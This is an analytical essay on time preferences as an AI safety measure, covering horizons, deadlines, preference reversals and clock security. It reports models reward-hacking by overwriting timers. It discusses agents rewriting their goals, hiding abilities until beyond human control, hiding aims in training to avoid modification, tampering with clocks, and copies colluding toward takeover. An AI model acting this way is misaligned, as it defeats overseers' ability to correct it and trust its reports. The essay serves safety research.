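A deadline agent's attitude to timing risk depends entirely on where the deadline falls. With H = 9, the certain reward comes too late, so the agent takes the gamble. From H = 10 to H = 18, it takes the certain reward. From H = 19 onwards, every possible arrival is in time, so it is indifferent between the two. An agent that is about to miss its deadline may therefore take a gamble with a very small chance of success, because a late success is worth no more to it than a failure.

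DeJarnette and colleagues also describe a way to change the agent's attitude to risk while keeping the discounting. The agent applies another function to each discounted value before averaging. If that function is the logarithm, γ^T becomes T × ln γ, which changes by the same amount with each step of delay, so the agent is indifferent to timing risk, like a minimum-time agent. If the function is more concave than the logarithm, the agent prefers a known date to an uncertain one with the same average delay.

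However, this change has a side effect. Compare an even chance of $100 today or $20 tomorrow with an even chance of $20 today or $100 tomorrow. Preferring the first option seems sensible, since it pairs the larger prize with the earlier date. DeJarnette and colleagues call this preference stochastic impatience. They prove that in a very wide class of models, if the smallest possible prize is small enough compared with the largest, an agent that ever prefers the certain date in an even-chance timing lottery must, in some other choice, prefer to pair the larger prize with the later date. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) argues in response that the conflict isn't fundamental, and constructs a class of models in which the agent is stochastically impatient and always prefers certain dates. So the conflict is a reason to choose the model carefully, but it doesn't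 rule out an agent that dislikes uncertain dates.

Indifference to timing risk makes most sense when an agent repeats a task many times, since long and short waits then average out. *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, an overview of planning under uncertainty, points out that an agent can rationally care about more than the average in a one-off, high-stakes decision, such as a quiz-show contestant's choice of whether to try the million-dollar question.

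### Rewards that may never arrive

Suppose a plan reaches its goal at the next step with 99% probability and otherwise never reaches it. T is then infinite 1% of the time, so E[T] is infinite. E[T] is also infinite for a plan with a 99% chance of arriving in a million steps and a 1% chance of never arriving, so a minimum-time agent is indifferent between the two plans. It would also prefer a certain arrival in a million steps to a 99.99% chance of arriving at once. *Path Planning for Minimizing the Expected Cost until Success* (2018) therefore requires the chance of never succeeding to be zero, which is true of few real tasks.

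Discounting doesn't have this problem, because a reward that never arrives is worth 0. A deadline doesn't have it either, because a reward that never arrives counts the same as a late one. Only the minimum-time agent needs an extra rule for this case, and how far ahead the agent looks depends on the rule.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) offers two rules. One assigns a finite penalty, D, to failure. In the paper's example, someone remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have a ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice. With a penalty of 1,000 steps, a 1% chance of never arriving counts as ten steps, so the agent would wait up to about ten steps longer to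 remove that chance.

If the agent incurs the penalty D only when it is stuck, a situation where it might still reach the goal can look worse than one where it can't. Suppose D is 100, and the only available action costs 1.01 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal and a 99% chance of getting stuck. The expected cost is 1.01 + 99, or 100.01, which is more than the 100 for being stuck already. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and incur D whenever the expected cost of going on is D or more.

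Their other rule is for cases where no finite penalty for failure seems right, such as a climb of Mount Everest that might kill the climbers. The agent first maximises the probability of ever reaching the goal, then chooses the quickest plan that achieves that maximum. This would be a terrible rule for a short-sighted agent, because the agent would spend a million steps on precautions to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.91%, and those precautions could well include gathering resources or removing possible obstacles. Kolobov and colleagues show that the two rules eventually recommend the same plans as the penalty D grows, so a very high penalty causes the same problem.

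*Robust Combination of Local Controllers* (2013) describes a robot planner that looks for the lowest-cost route with at least a chosen probability of success. When the required probability was lower, the planner found a much shorter route through a risky gap between obstacles. An agent with this rule has no reason to keep adding precautions once it reaches the required probability.

Discounted step penalties already include a penalty for failure. If the agent never reaches the goal, they add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is also the effective horizon. As γ approaches 1, this total grows without limit, and the agent comes closer to putting the probability of success above everything else.

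Time limits in training differ from deadlines, although they look similar. When a robot in Vasan and colleagues' experiments runs out of time, the researchers move it to a new starting position, leave the target where it was and keep counting steps, including the time the move takes. If the limit is 100 steps, a move counts as 20, and the robot succeeds 25 steps after its third failure, its total reward is −385. A success at step 385 is still better than one at step 400, so the time limit doesn't give the robot a horizon. Vasan and colleagues treat the limit as a setting that the learning system can adjust, not as part of the task.

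### Impatience without a horizon

A minimum-time agent is impatient in that it always wants its reward sooner, but it can still make very long investments. This is clearest when it repeats the same task. Suppose it receives a reward every 10 steps and could spend 100 steps building a tool that cuts each later wait to 5 steps. If it cares only about the next reward, it refuses, because building the tool would delay that reward from step 10 to step 105. If it cares about the average wait over N rewards, it compares 10 steps without the tool to 5 + 100/N steps with it, so the tool is worth building for any N above 20. Over 1,000 rewards, the tool cuts the average wait from 10 steps to 5.1.

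If the rewards never end, time spent up front to shorten later waits adds nothing to the average wait. The agent would spend a million steps to cut each wait from 10 steps to 9.99, even though it would need 100 million rewards to recover the time. So an agent told to keep waits as short as possible can end up planning arbitrarily far ahead. It would have the same reason to acquire computers, money or influence if they sped up its later work.

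An agent with a 100-step deadline, counted from the moment of choice, doesn't build the tool, because it would collect 10 rewards without it and none with it. With a 200-step deadline it would collect 20 either way, and with 210 steps it would collect 21 without the tool and 22 with it. A discounting agent builds the tool if γ^95 × (1 + γ^5) is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.993, or a half-life of 97 steps. At γ = 0.99 it carries on without the tool.

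Engineers who measure performance by the average wait will tend to favour patient agents for the same reason. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured reward per step, which is one divided by the average wait, for agents collecting 40 rewards from two clusters in a simple grid world. When the rewards were more spread out, weaker discounting and longer planning horizons gave better results.

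Assigning a penalty D to failure limits a minimum-time agent's patience, but it still doesn't create a horizon. If a goal has a 2% chance of arriving at each step, the expected remaining wait is always 50 steps, however long the agent has already waited, so an agent with D = 100 never gives up. Nearly 2% of its waits will last more than 200 steps, and those late arrivals still affect its choices.

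Of the three preferences, only the deadline sets a horizon by definition. A designer can also give a minimum-time agent with a single goal a horizon by stopping the count at H, so that the agent minimises the expected value of the smaller of T and H. The agent then prefers earlier arrivals up to H and ignores everything after it. But this limit acts as a deadline and again makes the agent favour gambles. With H = 10, the certain arrival at step 10 counts as a wait of 10 steps, while the even chance of step 1 or step 19 counts as an average wait of only 5.5.

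## The starting point of the count: clocks, moving deadlines and changes of mind

The rule "rewards count only if they arrive within eight hours" leaves open when the eight hours begin. A fixed deadline stays at the same time. If the accounts agent starts work at 9 a.m. with a fixed deadline of 5 p.m., a reward at 6 p.m. never counts, no matter when the agent considers it. A moving deadline is always eight hours from the present, so by noon it has moved from 5 p.m. to 8 p.m. The oracle in *Can time preferences make AI safe?* has a fixed deadline. The accounts agent in the earlier examples had a moving one, since it looked eight hours ahead each time it considered breaking into the reward log.

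As a fixed deadline approaches, a slow scheme has less time to pay off. The risk is therefore greatest at the start, and an agent with 1,000 hours left would break in on its first day. Once the deadline passes, the agent has no reason to do its job, because nothing after that point matters to it. An agent with a moving deadline can work indefinitely and never looks more than eight hours ahead. But times that it used to ignore keep coming within those eight hours, which can make it abandon its own plans.

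### Which plans last

An agent is time-consistent if it still prefers its earlier plan later on, provided it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter analyse this with a discount matrix, a table that gives the weight of a reward on each date for each moment at which the agent might be choosing. Here is part of the matrix for four time preferences:

| Preference | Moment of choice | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Reward at step 4 |
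|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.5 | Step 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| | Step 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Fixed deadline at step 3 | Step 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moving deadline of 3 steps | Step 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) | Step 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| | Step 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when its weights at each later moment are its original weights multiplied by a single number. Discounting meets this condition because every weight doubles between step 0 and step 1. A fixed deadline also meets it, because no weight changes. The moving deadline does not, because the weight on step 4 rises from 0 to 1 while the others stay the same. Hyperbolic discounting also fails the condition, because the weight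 on step 1 doubles while the weight on step 4 rises by only a quarter. Whenever the relative weight of two dates changes, the agent will change its mind about which it prefers for some pair of rewards on those dates.

If the weights depend only on the delay, discounting by a constant factor γ per step is the only time-consistent choice. Every other consistent scheme fixes a weight for each date at the start and keeps it. These schemes don't necessarily make an agent short-sighted. For example, giving date k the weight k^(−α), which makes an agent more far-sighted as it ages, is time-consistent, as Hutter notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006).

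### A reversal, step by step

Suppose an agent with a moving deadline of three steps can choose between a reward of 1 at step 2 and a reward of 10 at step 4, and doesn't have to commit until step 1. At step 0, the 10 is four steps away, which is past the deadline, so the agent ignores it and plans to take the 1. At step 1, the 10 is three steps away and counts in full, so the agent switches to the 10.

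Judged from step 0, the switch replaces a plan worth 1 with a plan worth 0, even though it looks like an improvement. So at step 0 the agent would give up any reward smaller than 1 to prevent the switch. It might lock in its choice, remove the option of waiting or rewrite its own goals. At step 1 it would give up any reward smaller than 9 to undo the lock. An agent that designers made short-sighted for safety can therefore have a reason to tamper with itself, and its earlier and later selves can waste resources working against each other.

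A discounting agent has no such reason to bind its later self, because its later self will keep to the plan anyway. With γ = 0.3, the reward of 1 is worth 0.09 at step 0 and the reward of 10 is worth 0.081, so the agent plans to take the 1. At step 1 they are worth 0.3 and 0.27. Both values have grown by the same factor, so the agent still takes the 1.

Geometric discounting keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time only while γ stays the same. Gan, Hennes and colleagues, in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, describe an agent that chooses between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. With γ = 0.95, it plans to wait for the 110. If γ falls to 0.75 one step later, it takes the 100 instead. An agent that foresaw the change would want to prevent it.

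In the extreme case γ = 0, Lattimore and Hutter's condition fails because a reward's weight jumps from 0 to 1 when the reward arrives. But an agent that cares only about the present step has no preference about what it does later, so it would not give up anything to constrain its later actions.

### Always one more step

Lattimore and Hutter give a worst-case example of a moving deadline. Their agent counts only rewards at the present step and the next one. It can collect a reward once, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step it prefers to wait for the 2/3, and at the second it prefers to wait for the 3/4. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never receives anything. A discounting agent with γ = 0.9 collects at the third step, and an agent with a fixed deadline at step 100 waits until then and receives 100/101.

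Such failures may be rare in practice. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which works like a moving deadline. Lattimore and Hutter observe that this seldom causes serious problems of this kind, and they presume the reason is that few strategic games have rewards that keep improving for a player who waits.

An agent that can predict its own changes of mind can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. In the cashing-in example, it waits if it expects to cash in at the next step, and cashes in now if it expects not to. The two stable plans are therefore to cash in at odd-numbered steps or at even-numbered steps. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable plan always exists, but there can be several with different payoffs, which they see as another reason to choose time-consistent preferences. Gan and colleagues show that the computation needed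 to find a stable plan can grow exponentially with the size of the problem when γ varies over time, but grows much more slowly when γ is constant.

Small inconsistencies cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, as the agent judges it at the start, by adding up how much the weights shift from one moment to the next. A designer could use this result to give a discounting agent a finite horizon. If γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent ignores everything 100 or more steps away, the bound limits the loss to at most about 0.0005. The bound doesn't help with an undiscounted moving deadline, because a reward gets full weight as soon as it comes within the deadline.

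### Hyperbolic discounting and rationality

Hyperbolic discounting causes preference reversals even without a deadline. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday, the agent will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, so the agent hopes to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 only 15, so it takes the 16.

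Miller and Yampolskiy argue that such an agent can be perfectly rational in the economist's sense. At each moment it can compare any two options, its rankings never form a cycle, and it takes the option it ranks highest. The definition does not require the Monday agent and the Tuesday agent to agree, just as two people with different tastes can both be rational. This is correct, but the definition is so weak that the same agent could pay on Monday to lock in the 30 and pay again on Tuesday to remove the lock.

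They also expect inconsistency to be common in advanced AI. If an AI's goals emerge unpredictably, they think those goals will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most discount functions are. An AI that takes its goals from people might also take on their inconsistency. The first argument is weak because it relies on the number of possible functions and doesn't show which ones training tends to produce. However, some institutions use declining discount rates deliberately. The economist Webb notes that various European institutions have adopted them, while US public institutions use constant rates.

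How an inconsistent agent behaves depends on whether it foresees its changes of mind. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) calls an agent naive if it assumes that its future self will value options as it does now, and sophisticated if it predicts the change. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) gives the example of someone who has to ship a package. Shipping takes effort once, and each day of delay adds some inconvenience. The person has a present bias, so they multiply all future burdens by some β below 1. Suppose the burden of shipping is 10, each day of delay adds 1, and β is 0.8. The burden is 10 if the person ships today but seems to be only 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 if they ship tomorrow, so a naive person puts it off every day.

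In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) produced this behavior in a simulated agent. At any step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000 that took six steps in a row to reach. They recorded its plan at each step and checked whether the next action matched. With ordinary discounting, they found no reversals at any of the ten values of γ they tried. With hyperbolic discounting, they found reversals at only one of eleven settings, where the agent broke its plan at all 200 steps. Each time, it planned to take the 4 now and start on the 1,000 at the next step. It finished with 792, while far-sighted agents earned 33,000.

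A sophisticated agent might instead rewrite its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest it could replace 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the rewrite. If the agent does this on Monday, then on Tuesday it still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits for the 30. The rewrite ties the weights to fixed dates, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires.

Self-modification can also turn a moving deadline into a fixed one. At 9 a.m., an agent that looks eight hours ahead wants its later selves to care about rewards up to 5 p.m. and doesn't mind what they do afterwards. If it can edit itself easily, it will fix its deadline at 5 p.m., and after that time it will have no reason to do anything. A designer who wants the deadline to keep moving therefore has to stop the agent from changing it.

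Miller and Yampolskiy also discuss why an agent might not change its own preferences. Its creators may have blocked such changes, or the agent may dislike them because they conflict with its other goals. It may hide its ability to change itself until people can no longer control it, or be too busy acquiring resources to spend even a few nanoseconds on the change. It could also bind its future self in other ways, such as reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information so that it has to rely on its earlier self's plan. Binding its future self like this would be a strange and possibly dangerous side effect of a safety measure.

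### Seventy years at ten per cent

Tying weights to fixed dates can also have the odd side effect of making an agent seek time travel. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, an online post by Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent with a discount rate of 10% a year, counted from a fixed starting date. After 70 years, a reward counts for only about 0.1% as much as it would have at the start. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible, its best plan from about then on is to search for a way back to the early years, when each reward counts for far more. The agent would have endorsed the same plan at the start, so it hasn't changed its mind.

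Lattimore and Hutter's results don't depend on the weights of past dates, because their agents can't affect the past. If that assumption fails, a fixed deadline is even worse than discounting. Once the deadline has passed, future rewards have no weight, so even the smallest chance of affecting the time before it outweighs everything else the agent could do. The usual discounted return avoids this problem because it restarts from the present at every step and gives the past no weight.

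Armstrong's repair relies on corrigibility, which here means that people can change an agent's goals while compensating it for any loss. They would repeatedly cut the weight of past dates to zero, or to something small, so that the agent never has much reason to travel back in time. Armstrong admits that the agent could still build other agents to discover time travel and return to the present with extra resources. Capping the agent's utility at each moment would make this less attractive.

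Commenters on the post objected that an agent with no discounting would also value time travel, because reaching the past would give its resources longer to grow. Armstrong replied that this makes the past useful to the agent, whereas discounting makes the past valuable in itself. Another objection was that one more hour of research into time travel would hardly raise the chance of success, so the research might still be a poor use of time. But if the weight given to the present keeps falling and the chance of success does not, this only postpones the problem.

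One commenter put the probability of useful time travel hundreds of orders of magnitude below 0.1%. Armstrong answered that exponential discounting eventually shrinks a weight below most small probabilities. At 10% a year, it takes about 2,200 years to shrink a weight by 100 orders of magnitude. But the post also mentions agent designs that discount by 90% a second, and for those the same reduction takes 100 seconds. Armstrong thinks that rational agents shouldn't discount at all, and that the repair is for designs that need discounting for practical reasons.

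### Choosing a clock

Time travel is far-fetched, but an agent that can set back its own clock may be able to achieve much the same thing. The clock is part of the preference, and a designer can count agent steps, processor time, calendar time or the time until a person confirms the result. These clocks behave differently when someone pauses, speeds up or copies the agent:

| Clock | Effect of a pause | Effect of a speed-up | Effect of copying | How the agent could gain time |
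|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent steps | The count stops | The deadline comes sooner in real time | Each copy has its own count | Take fewer, longer steps |
| Processor time | The count stops | A faster chip does more before the deadline | Each copy has its own count | Sit idle while outside events continue |
| Calendar time | The count continues | The agent does more before the deadline | All copies share the same date | Change the date it reads |
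| Human confirmation | The wait continues | The person still takes as long to check | Copies compete for the person's attention | Pressure the person or fake the confirmation |

The first two clocks have a serious weakness because they barely count time the agent spends asleep. Suppose the accounts agent starts a separate program that needs ten hours to break into the reward log, then sleeps until the program finishes. The agent uses almost no processor time, and the sleep may count as a single step, so the scheme fits within a very short horizon. Discounting has a related problem when steps vary in length.

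Calendar time removes this loophole, but a deadline that is safe for a slow agent may be too long for a fast one. If all ten hours of the break-in were the agent's own thinking, an agent running 100 times faster would finish in six minutes. The designer would have to shorten the deadline each time the agent got faster.

A copy of an agent might inherit the original's step count or start again from zero. If each copy starts from zero, an agent with a fixed deadline in steps might leave a long scheme to a series of copies. Whether the agent would want to do this depends on how much it cares about the copies' rewards.

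Waiting for a person's confirmation comes closest to what the designer cares about, but people are slow. With a deadline of one hour, work that the agent finishes on Friday evening and its supervisor checks on Monday earns no reward. A minimum-time agent would prefer work that is quick to approve, even if other work would be more useful.

### What current agents know about time

A preference about calendar time can guide an agent only if the agent can tell the time. Language models have no internal clock, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *AgentTime*, so they have to infer the time from their context. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes the possible clues. While writing, a model that knows its own speed could estimate the elapsed time from the number of tokens it has produced. It is inactive between messages, so it can only infer the length of the gap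 from clues in the next message.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set times from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in only 4%. In one case, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It started counting from that point and answered after 15 minutes.

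The agents also estimated how long their finished runs had taken. With the full record available, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other clues, it was off by a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents were off by about 2.6. So if a deadline depends on the agent's own estimate, whoever controls those clues can lengthen or shorten it considerably. However, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that even agents with timestamps often failed to consider the age of their information when deciding whether to look something up again.

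Some agents seem to try to find out how much time they have. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an external signal to work out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. An agent doesn't need a particular time preference to work out when its run will end, but it would need the same skill to exploit a deadline.

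### Protecting the clock

An agent benefits from tampering with the clock only if it cares about the clock's reading. Stopping the clock then helps it because every later reward counts as arriving in time. If the agent cares about real time instead, a false clock misleads it without giving it anything it wants.

AI systems have already interfered with timers when their scores depended on them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program but stopped the scoring system from measuring the program's real running time. A table in the report shows that 6 of 24 runs on this kind of task involved cheating, such as overwriting the timer or copying the correct answer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) also reports that agents produced code that bypassed timing mechanisms. These systems behaved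 as if they wanted a better score rather than an earlier reward, but both cases share the same weakness, which is that the agent can tamper with the clock.

The simplest defence is to keep the clock where the agent can't reach it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timer in a separate process, and *CANN Bench* (2026) rejects runs if their timing is no longer reliable. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put their timer outside the agent's container, the closed software environment it worked in. Their agents could check the time but couldn't see or change the official record.

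Security researchers have studied a harder version of the problem, in which a protected program must tell the time on a computer that an attacker controls. Processors have a counter that rises at a fixed rate, but *TriHaRd* (2025) explains that the operating system can rewrite it and that software running a virtual machine can shift or rescale it. *Triad* (2023) points out that an attacker can also pause the program, which then cannot tell how long it was stopped. An agent that took over its host computer could interfere in the same ways with any clock that relied on the host.

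*Triad* proposes a group of servers that keep time together. After an interruption, a server requests the time from the others, or from an external time server if none of them can provide it. But someone who controls the computer or network can delay the reply. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, finds that many protected programs still depend on an untrusted operating system for both their local clock and their network connection.

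Physical clocks are harder to alter, and *Can time preferences make AI safe?* suggests basing one on radioactive decay. An agent can't change the decay rate with software, but it might change the detector's reading before it reaches the clock. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) therefore proposes AI chips with tamper detection that covers their real-time clock. The chips shut down if someone interferes with them.

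Special hardware isn't always enough. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) notes that the owner of one common security module can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. If the accounts agent slowed its clock by that much, eight hours on the clock would last almost 12 real hours, long enough to break into the log and start collecting. (Miller and Yampolskiy add that even a perfect clock measures only local time, which relativity slows near a black hole or at very high speed, but this hardly matters for an agent in a data centre.)

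An external clock that the operators control is the most practical of these remedies, as long as the agent can't take over the computer that runs it. To deal with delayed or missing signals, the designer could count a reward only if it carries a recent, verified timestamp. An agent that blocked the signal would then lose rewards instead of gaining time.

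## Whether a short horizon removes the motive to deceive or gain power

Even with a clock that the agent can't touch, a horizon makes the agent safe only if it really removes the motive to do harm. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A harmful scheme brings the agent no benefit until some delay D has passed.
2. The agent gives no weight to anything after its horizon, H.
3. H is shorter than D.
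4. The agent has no other reason to do harm.

If all four are true, the agent has nothing to gain from starting the scheme. For the accounts agent, D was ten hours and H was eight. But only a deadline preference gives later rewards no weight at all, so the argument works differently for the other preferences:

| Preference | Do rewards after H count? | When the agent would start a scheme |
|---|---|---|
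| Discounting | Yes, a little | When the payoff is large enough to make up for the wait |
| Deadline | No | When the scheme pays enough before H |
| Minimum-time | Yes, until the rewarding event happens | When the scheme brings the event sooner on average |
| Sooner-first | Only if nothing arrives earlier | When the scheme leads to the earliest reward available |

### How long a scheme takes

The delay D depends on what the agent can do, so it shrinks as systems improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to be hard to break into. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to gain control of the network's research systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's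 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. It notes elsewhere that real attacks that chain dozens of steps across many machines take human experts many hours, days or weeks.

Suppose a designer had timed GPT-6 Astra and chosen a 24-hour deadline because no scheme starting with such a break-in could pay off that quickly. In a typical run, the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would have finished the break-in with more than eight hours to spare. Discounting has the same problem. If the break-in multiplied the agent's reward by 100, a half-life under 6.4 hours would have been short enough to deter GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra would need one under 2.3 hours.

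These times are only a rough guide to D. The researchers told the models to break in, switched off their safeguards and used no human defenders, and a badly configured router gave the models a head start. Gaining control of a network is also only the first part of most schemes. But AISI expects that better tools or bigger budgets could improve the results. Some delays, such as the time it takes to build a factory, don't depend much on the agent's ability. D could therefore stay at months for seizing a country but fall to minutes for breaking into a reward log, so the designer has to set H by the quickest harmful scheme.

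Continuing to shorten H would make an agent more wasteful before making it less dangerous, according to one argument from an online debate about time-limited agents. The example is an agent that runs a fishing business and wants roughly what its owners want. With a horizon of 50 years, it looks after the fish stocks. With a horizon of one year, it catches every fish it can and sells the boats before the year ends. With a horizon of one second, it can hardly do anything, good or bad. Somewhere between a year and a second, shortening the horizon starts to make the agent less destructive. A more capable agent reaches this point at a shorter horizon, and for an extremely capable agent even a few seconds might be too long.

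The agent may also interpret H differently from the designer. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single conversation or work session. If an agent gets its reward after building one training environment, it probably can't take over the world first. But if it treats its whole deployment as one episode, taking over becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward.

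### A small reward now and a large penalty later

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. Refraining from pressing it, which gives up reward now to avoid a later loss, stands in for deception. An agent that gives later rewards no weight presses whatever the penalty, but a discounting agent presses only if its γ is under 0.1 per episode. At γ = 0.1, the weight on a reward halves every 0.3 episodes, or 2.4 hours if an episode is an eight-hour day. If the penalty were −1,000, γ would have to be under 0.001.

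An agent with a one-episode deadline presses the button no matter how large the penalty is, while an agent with a two-episode deadline does not press it. A sooner-first agent presses if the button offers the only reward available now. A minimum-time agent presses if it is waiting for its next positive reward. If it is waiting for some later event, its choice depends on whether pressing delays that event.

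However, even an agent with a one-episode deadline might not press the button. Suppose an agent of the same design faces the button in every episode. If they all press, each gets +1 for its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, a total of −9, whereas each gets 0 if none press. An agent might reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does and so made the same choice. It would then expect a reward of 0 rather than −9 in the current episode, the only one it cares about, if it doesn't press. This kind of reasoning is called superrationality.

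The predecessor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change the penalty. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will press, because pressing adds 1 whatever its predecessor did. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's may refrain. If p is the probability that the predecessor pressed given that the agent presses, and q is the same probability given that the agent refrains, pressing is worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10q. This agent therefore refrains if p is more than 10 percentage points above q, which doesn't require a strong connection between the two choices.

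In the case of deception, the benefit might be survival. If one version of an AI system reveals unwanted aims during training, this may lead to a large change in the system, so each version benefits if earlier versions hid their aims. This requires much more sophisticated reasoning than wanting a later reward, but a system capable of a long deception might well be capable of it.

### Doubt about which episode it is

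An agent can also refrain from pressing the button because it doesn't know where it is in time. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes the button so that pressing still brings +1 now, but the −10 goes to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. If it thinks there is a probability q that it is past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10q, so it refrains if q is above 10%. Because it might be one of the agents that receive the −10, it can refrain without caring about later agents or reasoning about similar ones.

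*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the effect with two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −1. Defecting is therefore better for a player if the other cooperates, and no worse if the other defects. But if there is a 50% chance that their actions will be swapped, each gets 0.5 on average when one cooperates and the other defects. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both are still selfish, but neither knows which of the two actions will count as their own.

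An AI system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use faces similar uncertainty, and might hide its aims in case the benefits arrive within its horizon. Redwood Research mentions a more speculative case, in which a short-sighted AI believes it is in a simulation run by a future AI that has already taken over. The future AI might reward simulated systems for helping with a takeover. An agent with a one-hour deadline has no reason to act for a reward that is years away, but in a simulation it could receive the reward within the hour.

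*Open Problems with Myopia* gives another example, in which an agent chooses between two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the agent +1. The second gives the agent -1 but gives the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that takes its own existence as given should press the first button. But the previous agent might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and then pressing the second button could improve its chances of existing. A deployed AI might reason in the same way and defer to the aims of its earlier versions.

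The essay suggests a deliberately "dumb" decision theory as a remedy. An agent that followed it would always defect against copies of itself, try to cheat on deals with agents it can't affect, never wonder who or when it is, and never change itself or build a successor that reasons differently. An agent that considers only what its actions cause comes close to this, but it earns less in many of these problems, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. One commenter objected that it isn't enough for the agent to be certain about its situation, since it could be certain that it was in a simulation. It would need a very specific belief about its origins, and the commenter doubted that developers can shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

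### A chain of one-day agents

People who deploy short-sighted agents usually have longer horizons themselves. Suppose the owner of a bank account deploys a new copy of a trading agent every morning, and each copy cares only about that day's profit. Each copy can give up $1 of its own profit to prepare a trade that will earn the next day's copy $3. If every copy does this, each copy after the first earns $2 more than if none did.

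One side of the debate about time-limited agents expected a chain of daily copies to act much like a single long-lived agent, and perhaps to seek power as that agent would. Today's profits are higher if yesterday's copy prepared for them. Over 100 days, an agent that plans as if it had ten days will therefore average a higher daily profit than one that plans for a single day. So developers who reward only daily profit should still expect to get the agent that plans for ten days.

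The other side replied that today's copy has no reason to prepare anything. It receives the 3 from yesterday's work whatever it does, yesterday's copy can't take the money back, and tomorrow's copy can't pay it for helping. Repeating the game doesn't change this, because yesterday's copy doesn't care how today's copy treats tomorrow's. The first side conceded that cooperating is irrational if only the effects of an action count, but argued that it is rational under some theories that also consider what similar agents will do.

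Each side is right about a different way of selecting agents. If training compares two copies that start the day with the same inherited trade, the one that prepares earns 3 − 1 = 2 and the selfish one earns 3, so training favours the selfish one. If training runs each policy for 100 days and compares the averages, the policy that prepares earns 1.97 more per day than the one that doesn't. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly argues that policy-gradient training, which strengthens individual actions according to the rewards that follow them, should teach agents to defect in such cases, while selection among whole policies might produce collusion.

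Comparing copies day by day doesn't completely solve the problem. A long-term strategy could include traps that subtract 2 from the reward of any copy that departs from it. A selfish copy would get 3 − 2 = 1 and an obedient copy would get 2, so even a copy that cared only about today would follow the long-term strategy.

A takeover poses a harder problem for the copies, because the early helpers get nothing until later ones succeed. Redwood Research compares this to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a stranded traveller promises to pay a driver on reaching town but has no selfish reason to pay once there. A copy that gains control of the reward system could likewise reward only itself. Each helper also risks getting caught, so it would rather leave the work to the others. However, Redwood finds these obstacles only slightly reassuring. A copy with full control would give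 up almost nothing by rewarding the helpers, so caring even slightly about other copies might be enough to make it do so.

This offer works only if the helpers care about rewards that arrive late. A helper that cares only about rewards received within one day of calendar time would not value a reward that came a month later. But a helper that cares about the final score recorded for its actions, no matter when it is recorded, could still accept the deal.

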